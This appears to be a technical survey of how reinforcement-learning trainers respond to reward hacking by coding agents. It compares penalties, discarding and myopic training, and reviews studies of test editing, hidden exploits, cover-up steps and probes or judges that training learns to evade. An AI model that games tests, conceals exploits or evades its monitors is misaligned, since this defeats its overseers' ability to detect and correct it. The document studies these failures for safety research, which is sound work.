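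One commenter suggested that the filter favored problems where cheating was unnatural, so that talking about cheating was the most cheating-like response left. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because the researchers could often find an honest answer even where the model usually cheated. Another commenter asked whether the filter had missed some cheats. The researchers had found and removed two or three that their automatic judge missed, and an earlier multiple-choice version of the experiment, which needed no judge, gave the same result.

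Other objections are harder to answer. The researchers hadn't trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would test their explanation directly. They also reported that the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating and so partly taught the model to follow instructions. Another pointed out that training a model to write certain reasoning is different from reinforcing whatever internal process produced it. The experiment mainly supports conclusions about training a model to write the reasoning.

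The increase in cheating depended on changing the prompt between sampling and training, which RL usually doesn't do, so the result doesn't show that filtering out exploits normally makes cheating worse. The researchers thought this effect was almost certainly not why current models cheat. But the result does show that a perfect filter on outcomes can leave exploit-related reasoning in the training data. Suppose the agent in episode A also considered editing the tests at step 20, then repaired the bug honestly. Discarding D would leave that reasoning in A with a positive advantage. Over many groups this credit should average out, unless attempts with such reasoning pass more often than the rest.

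A narrow penalty has the same weakness, but worse. If the trainer penalizes step 25 and keeps D's final reward, the plan at step 20 gets +1 even though it led directly to the exploit. Masking the plan would remove this credit. Penalizing the plan would mean training against the agent's written reasoning, which could teach the agent to hide its plans.

### Removing the later payoff with MONA

The trainer can also prevent early steps from earning credit for a later exploit in the first place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

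$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training is myopic, meaning that no later reward counts toward the step. The overseer's judgment replaces those later rewards, and the overseer makes it without seeing what the action led to. In D, finding the test file would earn approval only if it looked like a sensible way to fix the bug. The reward at the end would not count toward step 12 or step 20, so the trainer wouldn't need to trace the blame back to them.

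Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that first wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate high-quality tests. In a second experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries. Ordinary RL, but not MONA, taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't detect it.

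The protection works only if approval isn't based on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model performed when given the summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. A trainer who scores early steps by sampling new endings to the episode would restore the same incentive if those endings can still include the exploit.

MONA gives up some ability in return. The agent can't learn a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see why the strategy's early steps help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent an exploit that pays off within one step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs, so the trainer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.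 In a 40-step coding task, the overseer would have to judge all 40 steps, while the language-model experiments had only two steps. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend improving the detection of exploits before turning to MONA.

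## What experiments show about legitimate learning

The formulas show how much of a whole-episode penalty falls on honest steps, but measuring how much ability an agent loses as a result requires experiments. The closest test is the December 2025 benchmark that compared penalties with discarding.

### Coding problems with tests that the model can overwrite

The benchmark's researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that checked each answer, `run_tests()`. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed only the model's version.

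Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps with no countermeasure, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it replaced the function even though its solution was correct.

The researchers ran each countermeasure with three random seeds. With perfect labels, the exploit rate was about 0% when they penalized exploits and 0.9% when they discarded whole episodes. Both methods produced better coding performance than training without the loophole.

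When every flag was correct, penalizing whole answers did no visible harm to legitimate learning. But the penalized answers contained little good work to discourage, because an exploit in this benchmark, by definition, included a solution that failed the real tests, and answers were at most 1,536 tokens long. If an agent took 24 useful steps before cheating, penalizing the whole episode would also discourage those steps.

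The 0.9% is surprising because discarding removed every exploit from training. The researchers point to answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function. These answers kept their full reward, so replacing the function became more common. Penalties discouraged this behavior as well as the exploits.

The researchers then tried less accurate monitors, some with simulated errors and some with real ones. Across all these monitors, exploits rose above 20% in one penalty run and four discarding runs. With three seeds per setup, chance could explain much of that difference. Discarding kept 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalizing, after adjusting for monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

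The failed penalty run used a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. A caught cheat earned 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so a cheat earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake would lose more too. In their later study, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 against such a monitor, so cheating pays mainly on problems the model rarely solves.

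Discarding answers failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, so the few exploits it missed made up a larger share of the rest.

The researchers attribute the lost coding performance to the episode-wide penalty, which also penalizes code that was not part of the exploit. They suggest that token-level rewards might reduce this harm, although monitors that can label individual tokens are harder to build.

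Their results fit this explanation, since the harm appeared only when the monitor made mistakes. A language-model judge, for example, caught 85% to 95% of exploits but was only about 50% accurate overall, so it must have flagged many honest answers. Penalties and discarding both reduced coding performance much more with this judge than with a probe. But the researchers didn't test token-level rewards, and with a gap of 2.3 points, such rewards could recover little in this environment.

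The paper version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical chat environment that partly rewards the model for telling patients what they want to hear. Models trained with the best countermeasures again performed nearly as well as models trained without a loophole.

### How large a penalty honest work needs

In *Countdown-Code*, a model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target number. It writes the expression in one file and can also edit the file that checks it. A correct answer is easy to verify, so the experiment can measure the true reward, which counts only genuine solutions, separately from the reward used in training.

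The main tests of countermeasures used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. About 1.2% of those answers were cheats, and RL then raised Qwen's cheating rate to 96%. The flat penalties lowered the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

| Countermeasure | Cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final evaluation | Declined as cheating spread |
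| Flat penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheats removed from the data before RL | Near zero | About 0.78, the highest |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none when tested | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Mild instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | About 0.4 |
| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | Zero |

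Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to use the loophole during training and removes it afterwards. The model then associates cheating with the instruction, but during training it cheats instead of solving the problems. A strict instruction reduced cheating but produced no solutions, so a low cheating rate alone is a poor measure of success.

The flat penalties worked, surprisingly, even though a detected exploit still earned more reward than an honest failure under the largest penalty. This is probably because the task was easy. With a penalty of 0.25, honest work earns more on average than a detected exploit once the model solves more than 75% of problems. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold falls to 25%. The same penalties would probably fail on harder tasks, as light penalties did on LeetCode.

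The flat penalties also reduced cheating on other coding problems. As the penalty increased, the share of passing answers that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested episode-wide penalties on an agent that had up to three turns to write code, run the tests and revise. They told the agent to pass by any means necessary. Their monitor gives each attempt a score $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the attempt passes the visible tests. The table shows the results for one training setup, averaged over 16 seeds.

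| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cheats among passing attempts | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

Across setups, penalty weights of 2 and 10 both kept cheats between 1% and 5% of passes. At a weight of 1, a caught cheat gets about the same reward as an honest failure, much as it does when a trainer zeroes the reward. With longer training at that weight, cheating eventually fell to zero.

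An honest pass in this table is not always a correct solution. With a penalty on whole attempts, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, but that is a large improvement on the 3% to 6% without a penalty. The penalty helped because cheating had been crowding out honest work. Jiang and colleagues didn't train an agent without the loophole, so it is unclear how much honest learning the penalty prevented.

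### Recovery actions that inherit blame

A whole-episode penalty can also penalize good work, and longer episodes contain more of it. To avoid this, the method in *R$^3$L* (2026) retries a failed attempt from the step where it went wrong, then masks the earlier steps that both attempts share.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes this problem in agents that solve math problems by running code. If an agent's program crashes and the agent fixes it, runs it successfully, and then misreads the output, GRPO gives the fix the same negative advantage as the misreading.

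The analysis separates recovery calls, which are tool calls made in the turn right after a failed one, from all other tool calls. If attempt $i$ contains $m_i$ tokens of tool calls, of which $r_i$ belong to recovery calls, the total credit for tool use is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i A_i}_{\text{recovery calls}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i - r_i) A_i}_{\text{other calls}},$$

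where $N$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote across the group. Attempts with a wrong final answer contribute

$$C^-_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{M^+}{M^-}}\sum_{i \in F} r_i$$

to the recovery term. Here $F$ is the set of wrong attempts, and $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the numbers of turns in correct and wrong attempts. This amount is negative whenever a wrong attempt contains a recovery call, whether or not the call worked.

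Recovery calls in correct attempts receive positive credit, so the overall effect depends on how often such calls occur in correct and wrong attempts. They were more common in wrong attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the retry rate was 60.6% in wrong attempts and 36.0% in correct ones. In a separate evaluation, the agent called a tool again in the next turn 89.4% of the time when its first call failed and 11.9% of the time when its first call succeeded.

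In a training run of 500 batches, the total credit for tool use was negative in 80.8% of batches. Much of this came from averaging the update over tokens, which gives long attempts more weight. If each attempt had been weighted equally, the total would have been negative in 8.2% of batches.

The agent also got worse at using its tool. On average, 69.4% of its calls ran successfully during the first 200 training steps, compared with 48.4% during the rest. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500.

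The proposed remedy raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens by the same amount, just enough to stop their average from being negative. Together with two other changes, it improved average accuracy over six math benchmarks by 4.61 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing only this remedy lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.97 points. This is fairly good evidence that negative credit for tool calls does harm, although the experiment didn't isolate recovery calls.

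If a trainer zeroes D's reward, D and any successful recoveries it contains are grouped with the wrong attempts. D may contain many recoveries, since agents often turn to cheating after honest repairs fail. Suppose A contains 100 tokens of recovery calls and the other three attempts contain 300 each. The table shows the sum of their advantages.

| D's final reward | Credit in A | Credit in B and C | Credit in D | Total |
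|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | +100 | −600 | +300 | −200 |
| Set to zero | +173 | −346 | −173 | −346 |
| Left out of the comparison | +141 | −424 | 0 | −283 |

Zeroing D's reward discourages recovery the most in this example. Keeping the reward discourages it the least, but only because D's recoveries get credit for a pass that the agent didn't earn. If D is left out, its recoveries get neither negative credit nor unearned credit, though recovery still gets negative credit from B and C. The tool-use experiments involved ordinary wrong answers, so the size of this effect in exploited episodes is unknown.

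### What false flags cost

The harm from a false flag depends on how training responds to it. An honest repair like episode A, with 40 steps that each get an advantage of +1, earns a total credit of 40. Discarding the episode removes all of that credit. An episode penalty that subtracts 2 from every step changes the total to −40, while a penalty of 2 on a single step leaves 38.

The table gives the average credit that remains at two false-positive rates, ignoring changes in the other attempts' advantages. In the first two rows, the monitor evaluates whole attempts and marks one step as the exploit in each attempt it flags. In the last two rows, it evaluates every step independently, and training discards or penalizes the whole attempt if any step is flagged.

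| False flags | Discarding | Episode penalty | One-step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of honest attempts | 38 | 36 | 39.9 |
| 30% of honest attempts | 28 | 16 | 39.4 |
| 5% of honest steps | 5.1 | −29.7 | 36 |
| 30% of honest steps | 0 | −40 | 16 |

When the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts, discarding the flagged episodes loses 5% of the credit, penalizing the whole episode loses 10%, and penalizing one step loses 0.25%. When it flags 30%, the losses are 30%, 60% and 1.5%.

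At a false-positive rate of 5% per step, an honest attempt of 40 steps avoids every flag only 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$), so rejecting every flagged episode would discard most honest attempts of that length. A trainer who uses a step-level monitor to reject whole episodes would need a far lower error rate or a rule that requires more than one flag.

If the flags are random, the table overstates the harm, because the effect of random penalties averages out over many groups and leaves only noise, which slows learning. Discarding flagged attempts leaves less data, so at a 30% flag rate the trainer needs about 1.4 times as many attempts to get the same number of usable ones.

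Systematic errors are worse, and a one-step penalty doesn't prevent the harm they do to the wrongly flagged step. Suppose half of all honest attempts succeed, every attempt reads the test files, and the monitor mistakes that step for an exploit 30% of the time. Under a one-step penalty, these false flags lower the reading step's average advantage from 0 to −0.6, so the agent learns to avoid a useful action. An episode penalty gives the reading step the same −0.6 but also adds −0.6 to the other 39 steps, so it does much more damage in total.

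### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a step-localized penalty with whole-episode rejection on the same detected exploits. The argument for local penalties therefore relies on calculations like these and on experiments with related problems. ECHO, for example, improved on training with the final reward alone, but it addressed ordinary tool-use errors rather than exploits. The Qwen team tested a token-level penalty on exploits but compared it only with training that had no monitor.

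*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to comparing a penalty on the exploit step with rejection of the whole episode. Li and Shi trained agents on tasks that required several file operations, with rules such as not overwriting a file the agent hasn't read and not submitting an untested change. They penalized the tokens of any action that broke a rule, and following a rule could earn a credit. When they instead added the same penalties and credits to the episode's single return, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate.

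This result supports local signals, but the setup differs from training on exploits in two ways. Breaking these rules didn't earn the agent a pass, so the final reward and the penalty weren't in direct conflict. The local signals also included credits for useful actions, which may account for much of the faster learning. Li and Shi's pilot on theorem proving also gives a reason to be careful with small comparisons. In one run, their method learned 2.4 times as fast as ordinary training, but the advantage reversed when they reran the same configuration.

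They also found that a local penalty can stop an agent from attempting its task. When they trained a theorem-proving agent only with penalties for steps that caused errors, its success rate fell to almost zero on all three seeds, because it could avoid every error by not attempting the proof. A penalty on exploits should be safer, since an honest failure doesn't trigger it. But if a monitor often flags honest steps and no attempt in the group passes, doing nothing could again be the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

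Assigning credit to actions more precisely doesn't help if nothing penalizes the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares GRPO with GiGPO, a method that also compares actions taken from the same state, in small grid-based safety tests. Agents converged to the same unsafe behavior under both. Neither method penalized detected exploits, and because the agents never tried the safe strategy, the finer credit had no good behavior to reinforce.

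Training can also respond to the whole attempt even when the monitor scores individual steps. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a probe that scores how much of each reasoning step is for show, with the scores then averaged over the attempt. If the average is too high, the attempt counts as a zero in the group's mean and standard deviation but contributes no update of its own. If D were flagged this way, A would get an advantage of +1.73, B and C would each get −0.58, and D would get no update. D, the caught cheat, would still do better than B and C, which failed honestly.

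A fair comparison between penalizing the exploit step and rejecting the whole episode would use the same monitor for both, on episodes long enough to contain substantial honest work before the exploit. It would also have to match the total size of the penalties, since a local penalty could otherwise do better or worse only because of how the trainer averages it. The final test would have to measure honest success with the loophole closed, since an agent can also reach a low exploit rate by giving up on the task.

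## Why every response gives some advantage to hidden exploits

An agent can also appear to cheat less because it has learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In episode D, an open exploit might be a command that rewrites the test file by name. A hidden one might change a configuration file so that the test runner skips the failing test. Both produce a passing result, but the monitor may catch the hidden one much less often.

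Suppose an exploit earns 1, honest work earns 0.35 on average, and the monitor catches 90% of open exploits but only 40% of hidden ones. Assume for now that it never flags honest work. If the trainer sets the reward for caught exploits to zero, open exploits earn 0.1 on average and hidden ones earn 0.6, which is more than honest work earns.

With a reward of −1 for caught exploits, open exploits earn $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ on average and hidden ones earn $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Honest work now earns more than either. But the gap between hidden and open exploits doubles from 0.5 to 1, so an agent that still cheats now gains more by hiding the exploit.

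Applying a local penalty of 2 and keeping the final reward gives the same two numbers at the exploit step. All the other steps, including the plan at step 20, earn 1 whether or not the monitor catches the edit. Continuing honestly earns 0.35 on average.

The effect of discarding is clearest after subtracting a baseline from the reward, here 0.5. An exploit that passes the filter gets a push of +0.5, and a caught one gets none. The average push is therefore 0.05 for open exploits, 0.30 for hidden ones and −0.15 for honest work. Discarding never discourages open exploits, and it favors hidden ones because they pass the filter more often.

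The concealment gap is how much more reward a hidden exploit earns than an open one, and the honest margin is how much more reward honest work earns than a hidden exploit. A good training response would have a small gap and a positive margin.

| Response | Concealment gap | Honest margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.65 |
| Zero reward | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reward of −1 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Local penalty of 2, at the exploit step | 1 | +0.15 |
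| Local penalty of 2, at the other steps | 0 | −0.65 |
| Discarding | 0.25 | −0.45 |

Discarding creates a smaller concealment gap than zeroing but has a worse honest margin. More generally, if the trainer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of a caught exploit,

$$\text{gap} = \lambda\,(q_o - q_h), \qquad \text{margin} = h - (1 - \lambda q_h),$$

where $q_o$ and $q_h$ are the shares of open and hidden exploits that the monitor catches, and $h$ is the average reward for honest work. Zeroing corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and a reward of −1 to $\lambda = 2$. A larger penalty increases both quantities, so it makes honesty more attractive than cheating and hidden cheating more attractive than open cheating.

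### Fewer exploits, but better hidden ones

Suppose 9% of attempts initially contain an open exploit and 1% contain a hidden one. In a standard simplification of policy-gradient training, the log of the ratio between two behaviors' frequencies changes in proportion to the difference in their average reward. The table shows the result after enough training for a reward difference of 1 to multiply that ratio by about 20.

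| Response | Attempts with an exploit | Share of exploits that are hidden | Attempts with an exploit the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 1.5% |
| None | 44% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Zero reward | 6.6% | 33% | 1.8% |
| Reward of −1 | 1.0% | 69% | 0.5% |
| Discarding | 18% | 19% | 3.6% |

A reward of −1 leaves the fewest exploits overall and the fewest that the monitor misses, even though hidden exploits make up the highest share of those that remain. The concealment gap alone is therefore a poor guide to which response is safest.

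Zeroing is more misleading because the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 8.5% to 4.8%, which looks like progress, while the share with a missed exploit rises from 1.5% to 1.8%. With longer training, hidden exploits would come to dominate because they still earn more reward than honest work.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an economic model of agents that understand the audits they face. Stronger auditing deters misconduct, but agents that still misbehave hide it better, so the chance of catching them can fall.

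The example also assumes that hiding an exploit has no downside and always succeeds. If hidden exploits passed the tests only half the time, they would earn 0.3 under zeroing, less than honest work.

### Tasks the agent can't solve honestly

Honest work earns 0.35 on average, but this varies widely between tasks. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, so $h$ should be the agent's solve rate on that task. Even with a reward of −1 for caught exploits, hidden exploits earn a higher average reward than honest work on any task that the agent solves less than 20% of the time. On a task it never solves, the reward for a caught exploit would have to be below −1.5 for honest work to earn more.

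Zeroing can't deter exploits on such a task. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if stopping earns nothing and getting caught only forfeits the reward, a violation with no other downside is never worse than stopping, and is strictly better unless detection is certain.

They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets could not be solved in the intended way. Agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. They expected to be punished by disqualification, which would make them lose at most the credit for the task, much like zeroing. This happened during evaluation, so it shows how agents can respond to such an incentive but not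 how training would reinforce the response.

One remedy is to reward the agent for stopping and honestly reporting that a task is impossible. If caught exploits receive a reward of −1, the report would need a reward above 0.2 to beat a hidden exploit. But a reward above 0.35 would also make stopping more attractive than trying on a task that the agent solves 35% of the time.

Another remedy is to train on easier tasks. When Wong and colleagues added easier coding problems, the model's starting solve rate rose from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the share of training runs in which exploits took over fell from 100% to 60%. The exploit would still have earned more than honest work, so the formula doesn't explain why some runs avoided it. Perhaps frequent honest successes made rare exploits less likely to stand out.

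False flags reduce the advantage of honest work over hidden exploits. If the monitor flags 10% of honest attempts and the trainer sets the reward for those flagged attempts to −1, honest attempts receive an average reward of $0.9 \times 0.35 - 0.1 = 0.215$, barely more than hidden exploits receive. A larger penalty restores the advantage only if the monitor flags hidden exploits more often than honest work.

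If the monitor never catches the hidden form, the penalty drops out of the formula for the honest margin. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a monitor that recognized only one type of exploit. A penalty eliminated that type, but the model used another type in about 26% of attempts. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

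The paper's own method leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two sets of parameters to the model, updates only one of them on flagged attempts, and removes that set after training. Open and hidden exploits receive the same reward during training, so hiding an exploit brings no advantage in reward. But undetected exploits still update the parameters that remain, so the method depends on the model storing them in the same place as detected ones. On arithmetic puzzles, cheating fell almost to zero after the removal, and the solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the base model's. The method also used a separate training environment with no loophole.

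Developers have begun to account for this incentive. The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes Anthropic describing a classifier for its higher-risk RL environments, which it modified so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

### Whether localization makes agents hide more

A local penalty applies only to what triggered the monitor, so the agent can learn from fewer attempts that the form of the edit led to the penalty. With a whole-episode reward of −1, all 40 steps of D get the same negative signal, and the agent could learn this only by comparing many attempts. If the local penalty covers only certain tokens, such as the name of the test file, the agent could learn to reach the same file through a wildcard.

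This argument is about the speed of learning, because under either response an open exploit still earns an average of −0.8 at the edit step and a hidden one earns 0.2. The same precision should also help the agent learn to continue honestly, which earns 0.35. But if the agent already tries hidden edits more often than honest repairs at that point, it may learn to hide first. No experiment has compared the two responses on this, so the faster learning and its effect on concealment are both inferences.

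The nearest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Agents told to evade a reviewer succeeded in 40.5% of cases with detailed feedback and 20.3% with only a rejection. However, the experiment involved no training, and the detailed feedback also included the history of earlier attempts.

The counterargument starts from the total penalty, which is −80 if training subtracts 2 from every step of D and −2 if it subtracts 2 only from the edit. Wong and colleagues warn that a monitor may teach evasion when its penalties make up too much of the reward. By that measure, penalizing only the edit looks safer over the whole episode, but the penalty has to outweigh the task reward at the edit to work at all. Their experiments penalized whole answers, so they don't show whether the total penalty or the penalty at the edit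 matters more.

A local penalty also leaves honest work better rewarded. If this raised the agent's solve rate from 0.35 to 0.45, the honest margin would improve by 0.1 under every response. The link between better reward and a higher solve rate is also an inference, and the benefit could be small. In the coding experiments described earlier, penalizing whole answers lowered performance by only about 2 percentage points compared with discarding them.

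Another argument for localizing the penalty applies when the agent uses a later step to hide an exploit. Suppose the agent edits the tests openly at step 25, then alters its command history at step 30, which lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 40%. If detection changes the whole episode's reward from 1 to −1, the cover-up raises the average reward from −0.8 to 0.2, and step 30 gets credit for the difference. If the trainer instead keeps the final reward and applies the penalty only to step 25's advantage, step 30 gets a reward of 1 whether or not the monitor catches the edit. Training then doesn't favor hiding the exploit over taking a harmless step, though it still favors a less visible edit at step 25.

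This protection disappears if the trainer leaves flagged episodes out of the group comparison. With a baseline of 0.5, step 30 would get an average push of 0.05 without the cover-up and 0.30 with it. Leaving D out still seems the better default, but it brings back some incentive for cover-ups.

The talk *Optimization around Control* proposes separating the rewards for different steps, as MONA does, so that the monitored step gets no reward from the later task. In the example, the exploit would lose its reward of 1, leaving an average of $-0.9\lambda$ for the open form and $-0.4\lambda$ for the hidden one. Hiding the exploit would still reduce the average penalty, but an honest step with any positive approval would score higher than either form.

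### The December 2026 argument about safety rules

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies this kind of incentive analysis to safety rules. Its first premise is that the agent gets a positive reward for completing its mission and a negative one when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. This premise covers training with penalties, but not closing the loophole or training the model only to imitate honest examples.

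Another premise is that breaking the rule earns more on average, even after penalties, than respecting it. With the numbers used here, that holds for hidden exploits under zeroing, but under a reward of −1 it holds only on tasks that the agent solves less than 20% of the time. The conclusion therefore fails if honest work earns more on average than every violation the agent can find. It also fails if the agent never tries a violation during training, since RL can reinforce only what the agent does.

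Baum argues that when these premises hold, training can favor an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what its developers want. This claim goes further than the reward calculation supports, because an agent that had learned only a single exploit would earn the same reward without having any general attitude toward rules.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did respect a clear rule. Coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification, and five of the seven models cheated in 88% of episodes. After the researchers added one sentence saying which of the two took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. An agent that saw every rule as an obstacle would probably have kept cheating. But the experiment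 tested existing models, so more training with an imperfect monitor might still weaken this respect for clear instructions.

Baum makes a similar argument about motivated reasoning, in which the agent looks for reasons to justify what it already wants to do. If D's reasoning contains the excuse that the tests are probably outdated, and the agent then gets away with editing them, training gives the excuse the same positive advantage as the edit, even if the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly. The argument fails if such excuses are no more common in rewarded violations than in honest work, or if training gives the reasoning no credit.

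*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that motivated reasoning increased during RL on every task studied. A language model measured this by scoring how genuine the reasoning looked.

Baum also argues that separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell it from task training can learn to respect rules only during alignment training. This argument fails if good behavior carries over to tasks anyway, which *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes as the expected result for a standard model. But a model with the goal of helping users, trained to follow a company policy that conflicts with that goal, can earn the same reward by complying only when someone is monitoring it.

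In a longer companion argument, Baum and colleagues argue that reward can teach a rule only as a penalty to be weighed against other reward, and that training applies this penalty only when it detects a violation. An agent that complies only when a violation would be detected is therefore penalized no more than one that always complies. It also gets more reward on tasks where an undetected violation is the only way to succeed. In the formula, an agent that can predict perfectly what the monitor will catch has $q_h = 0$, so no penalty is large enough. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this argument gives only the direction of the pressure, not its strength. Without tasks that require an undetected violation, a preference for simpler behavior could favor the agent that always complies.

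Baum finally claims that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. Improving the monitor helps, but the agent can then look for new ways to evade it. In the example, catching 70% of hidden exploits would be enough for zeroing to favor honest work, because a hidden exploit would then earn only 0.3 on average. If the agent found another kind of exploit that the monitor caught only 20% of the time, it would earn 0.8 under zeroing and 0.6 even if detected exploits received −1. The claim fails if the environment allows no such exploit, or if the monitor improves before the agent finds one.

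## Evidence on whether training makes agents conceal exploits

The incentive model predicts that training against a monitor favors the exploits that the monitor misses, but it doesn't predict how readily a real model finds them or how much accuracy the monitor loses during training. Wong and colleagues measured both in their November 2026 study, which tried many ways of training against a monitor, ten times each.

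They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments. In the coding environment, a newer version of the one in their December 2025 benchmark, the model can replace the function that tests its answer. In the medical environment, it answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. In the third environment, it writes short biographies, and the reward weights the number of facts twice as heavily as their accuracy. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent facts, and the share of its claims supported by Wikipedia fell during training from 23% to 11%.

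Qwen wrote its answers without separate reasoning, so the monitors could only read the answer or the model's activations. In the coding environment, a run counted as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber correct answers.

### Weak monitors and evaded monitors

Wong and colleagues used two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which they trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, which scored each answer. In the coding environment, a flag subtracted 3 points from the model's reward, as much as passing the tests added. The model still ended up exploiting in most runs.

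That alone isn't evidence of concealment, because neither monitor was accurate enough at the start to make exploits earn less reward on average than honest attempts. The table shows the average rewards implied by each monitor's error rates before training. It assumes that 35% of honest attempts pass, roughly the rate when exploits begin to spread. The two simulated monitors take the true labels and flip a random 10% or 30% of them.

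| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy suppressed exploits at least as well as the probe and the judge, although on these numbers it should have been the worst of the four. Its errors were random, so a model couldn't learn to take advantage of them as it could with the more predictable errors of a probe or a judge. Average rewards are only a rough guide to what training reinforces, but this comparison is still the study's best evidence that exploits got through because the model learned to evade detection, and not just because the monitoring was weak.

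An exploit can escape the probe in two ways. The model may find one that the probe would have missed from the start, or training may shift the model's activations so that the same text no longer looks suspicious to the probe. Wong and colleagues measure the shift, which they call representation drift, by running the same answer $y$ through the trained model and the original one:

$$\text{drift}(y) = s_{\text{trained}}(y) - s_{\text{original}}(y)$$

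Here $s$ is the probe's suspicion score for an answer, from 0 to 1, so negative drift means the answer's score has fallen. In runs with the ordinary probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24. The probe flagged scores above 0.48, so a drop of 0.24 would let through an exploit that originally scored 0.6.

The model first learned exploits that the probe missed anyway, and its activations drifted only once exploits were common. It learned from the reward alone, since the trainers didn't optimize it directly against the probe's calculations. The drift was strong at the layer that the probe read and present at one nearby layer, but it didn't appear at an earlier layer or at two later ones. A second probe at a distant layer, kept out of the reward, might therefore still detect the exploits.

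A second judge looks less promising as a backup. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that were not. Some of this fall can be explained without evasion, because the training judge caught only 67% of exploits to begin with. If every answer became an exploit, its accuracy would drop from 86% to 67%, but the measured fall was larger.

Wong and colleagues also tested 70 features of the answers' text, and 37 correlated with the judge's accuracy on exploits. One feature associated with missed exploits appeared in 5% of exploits without a monitor and 29% with the judge. Each correlation was small, so no single feature explains why the judge failed.

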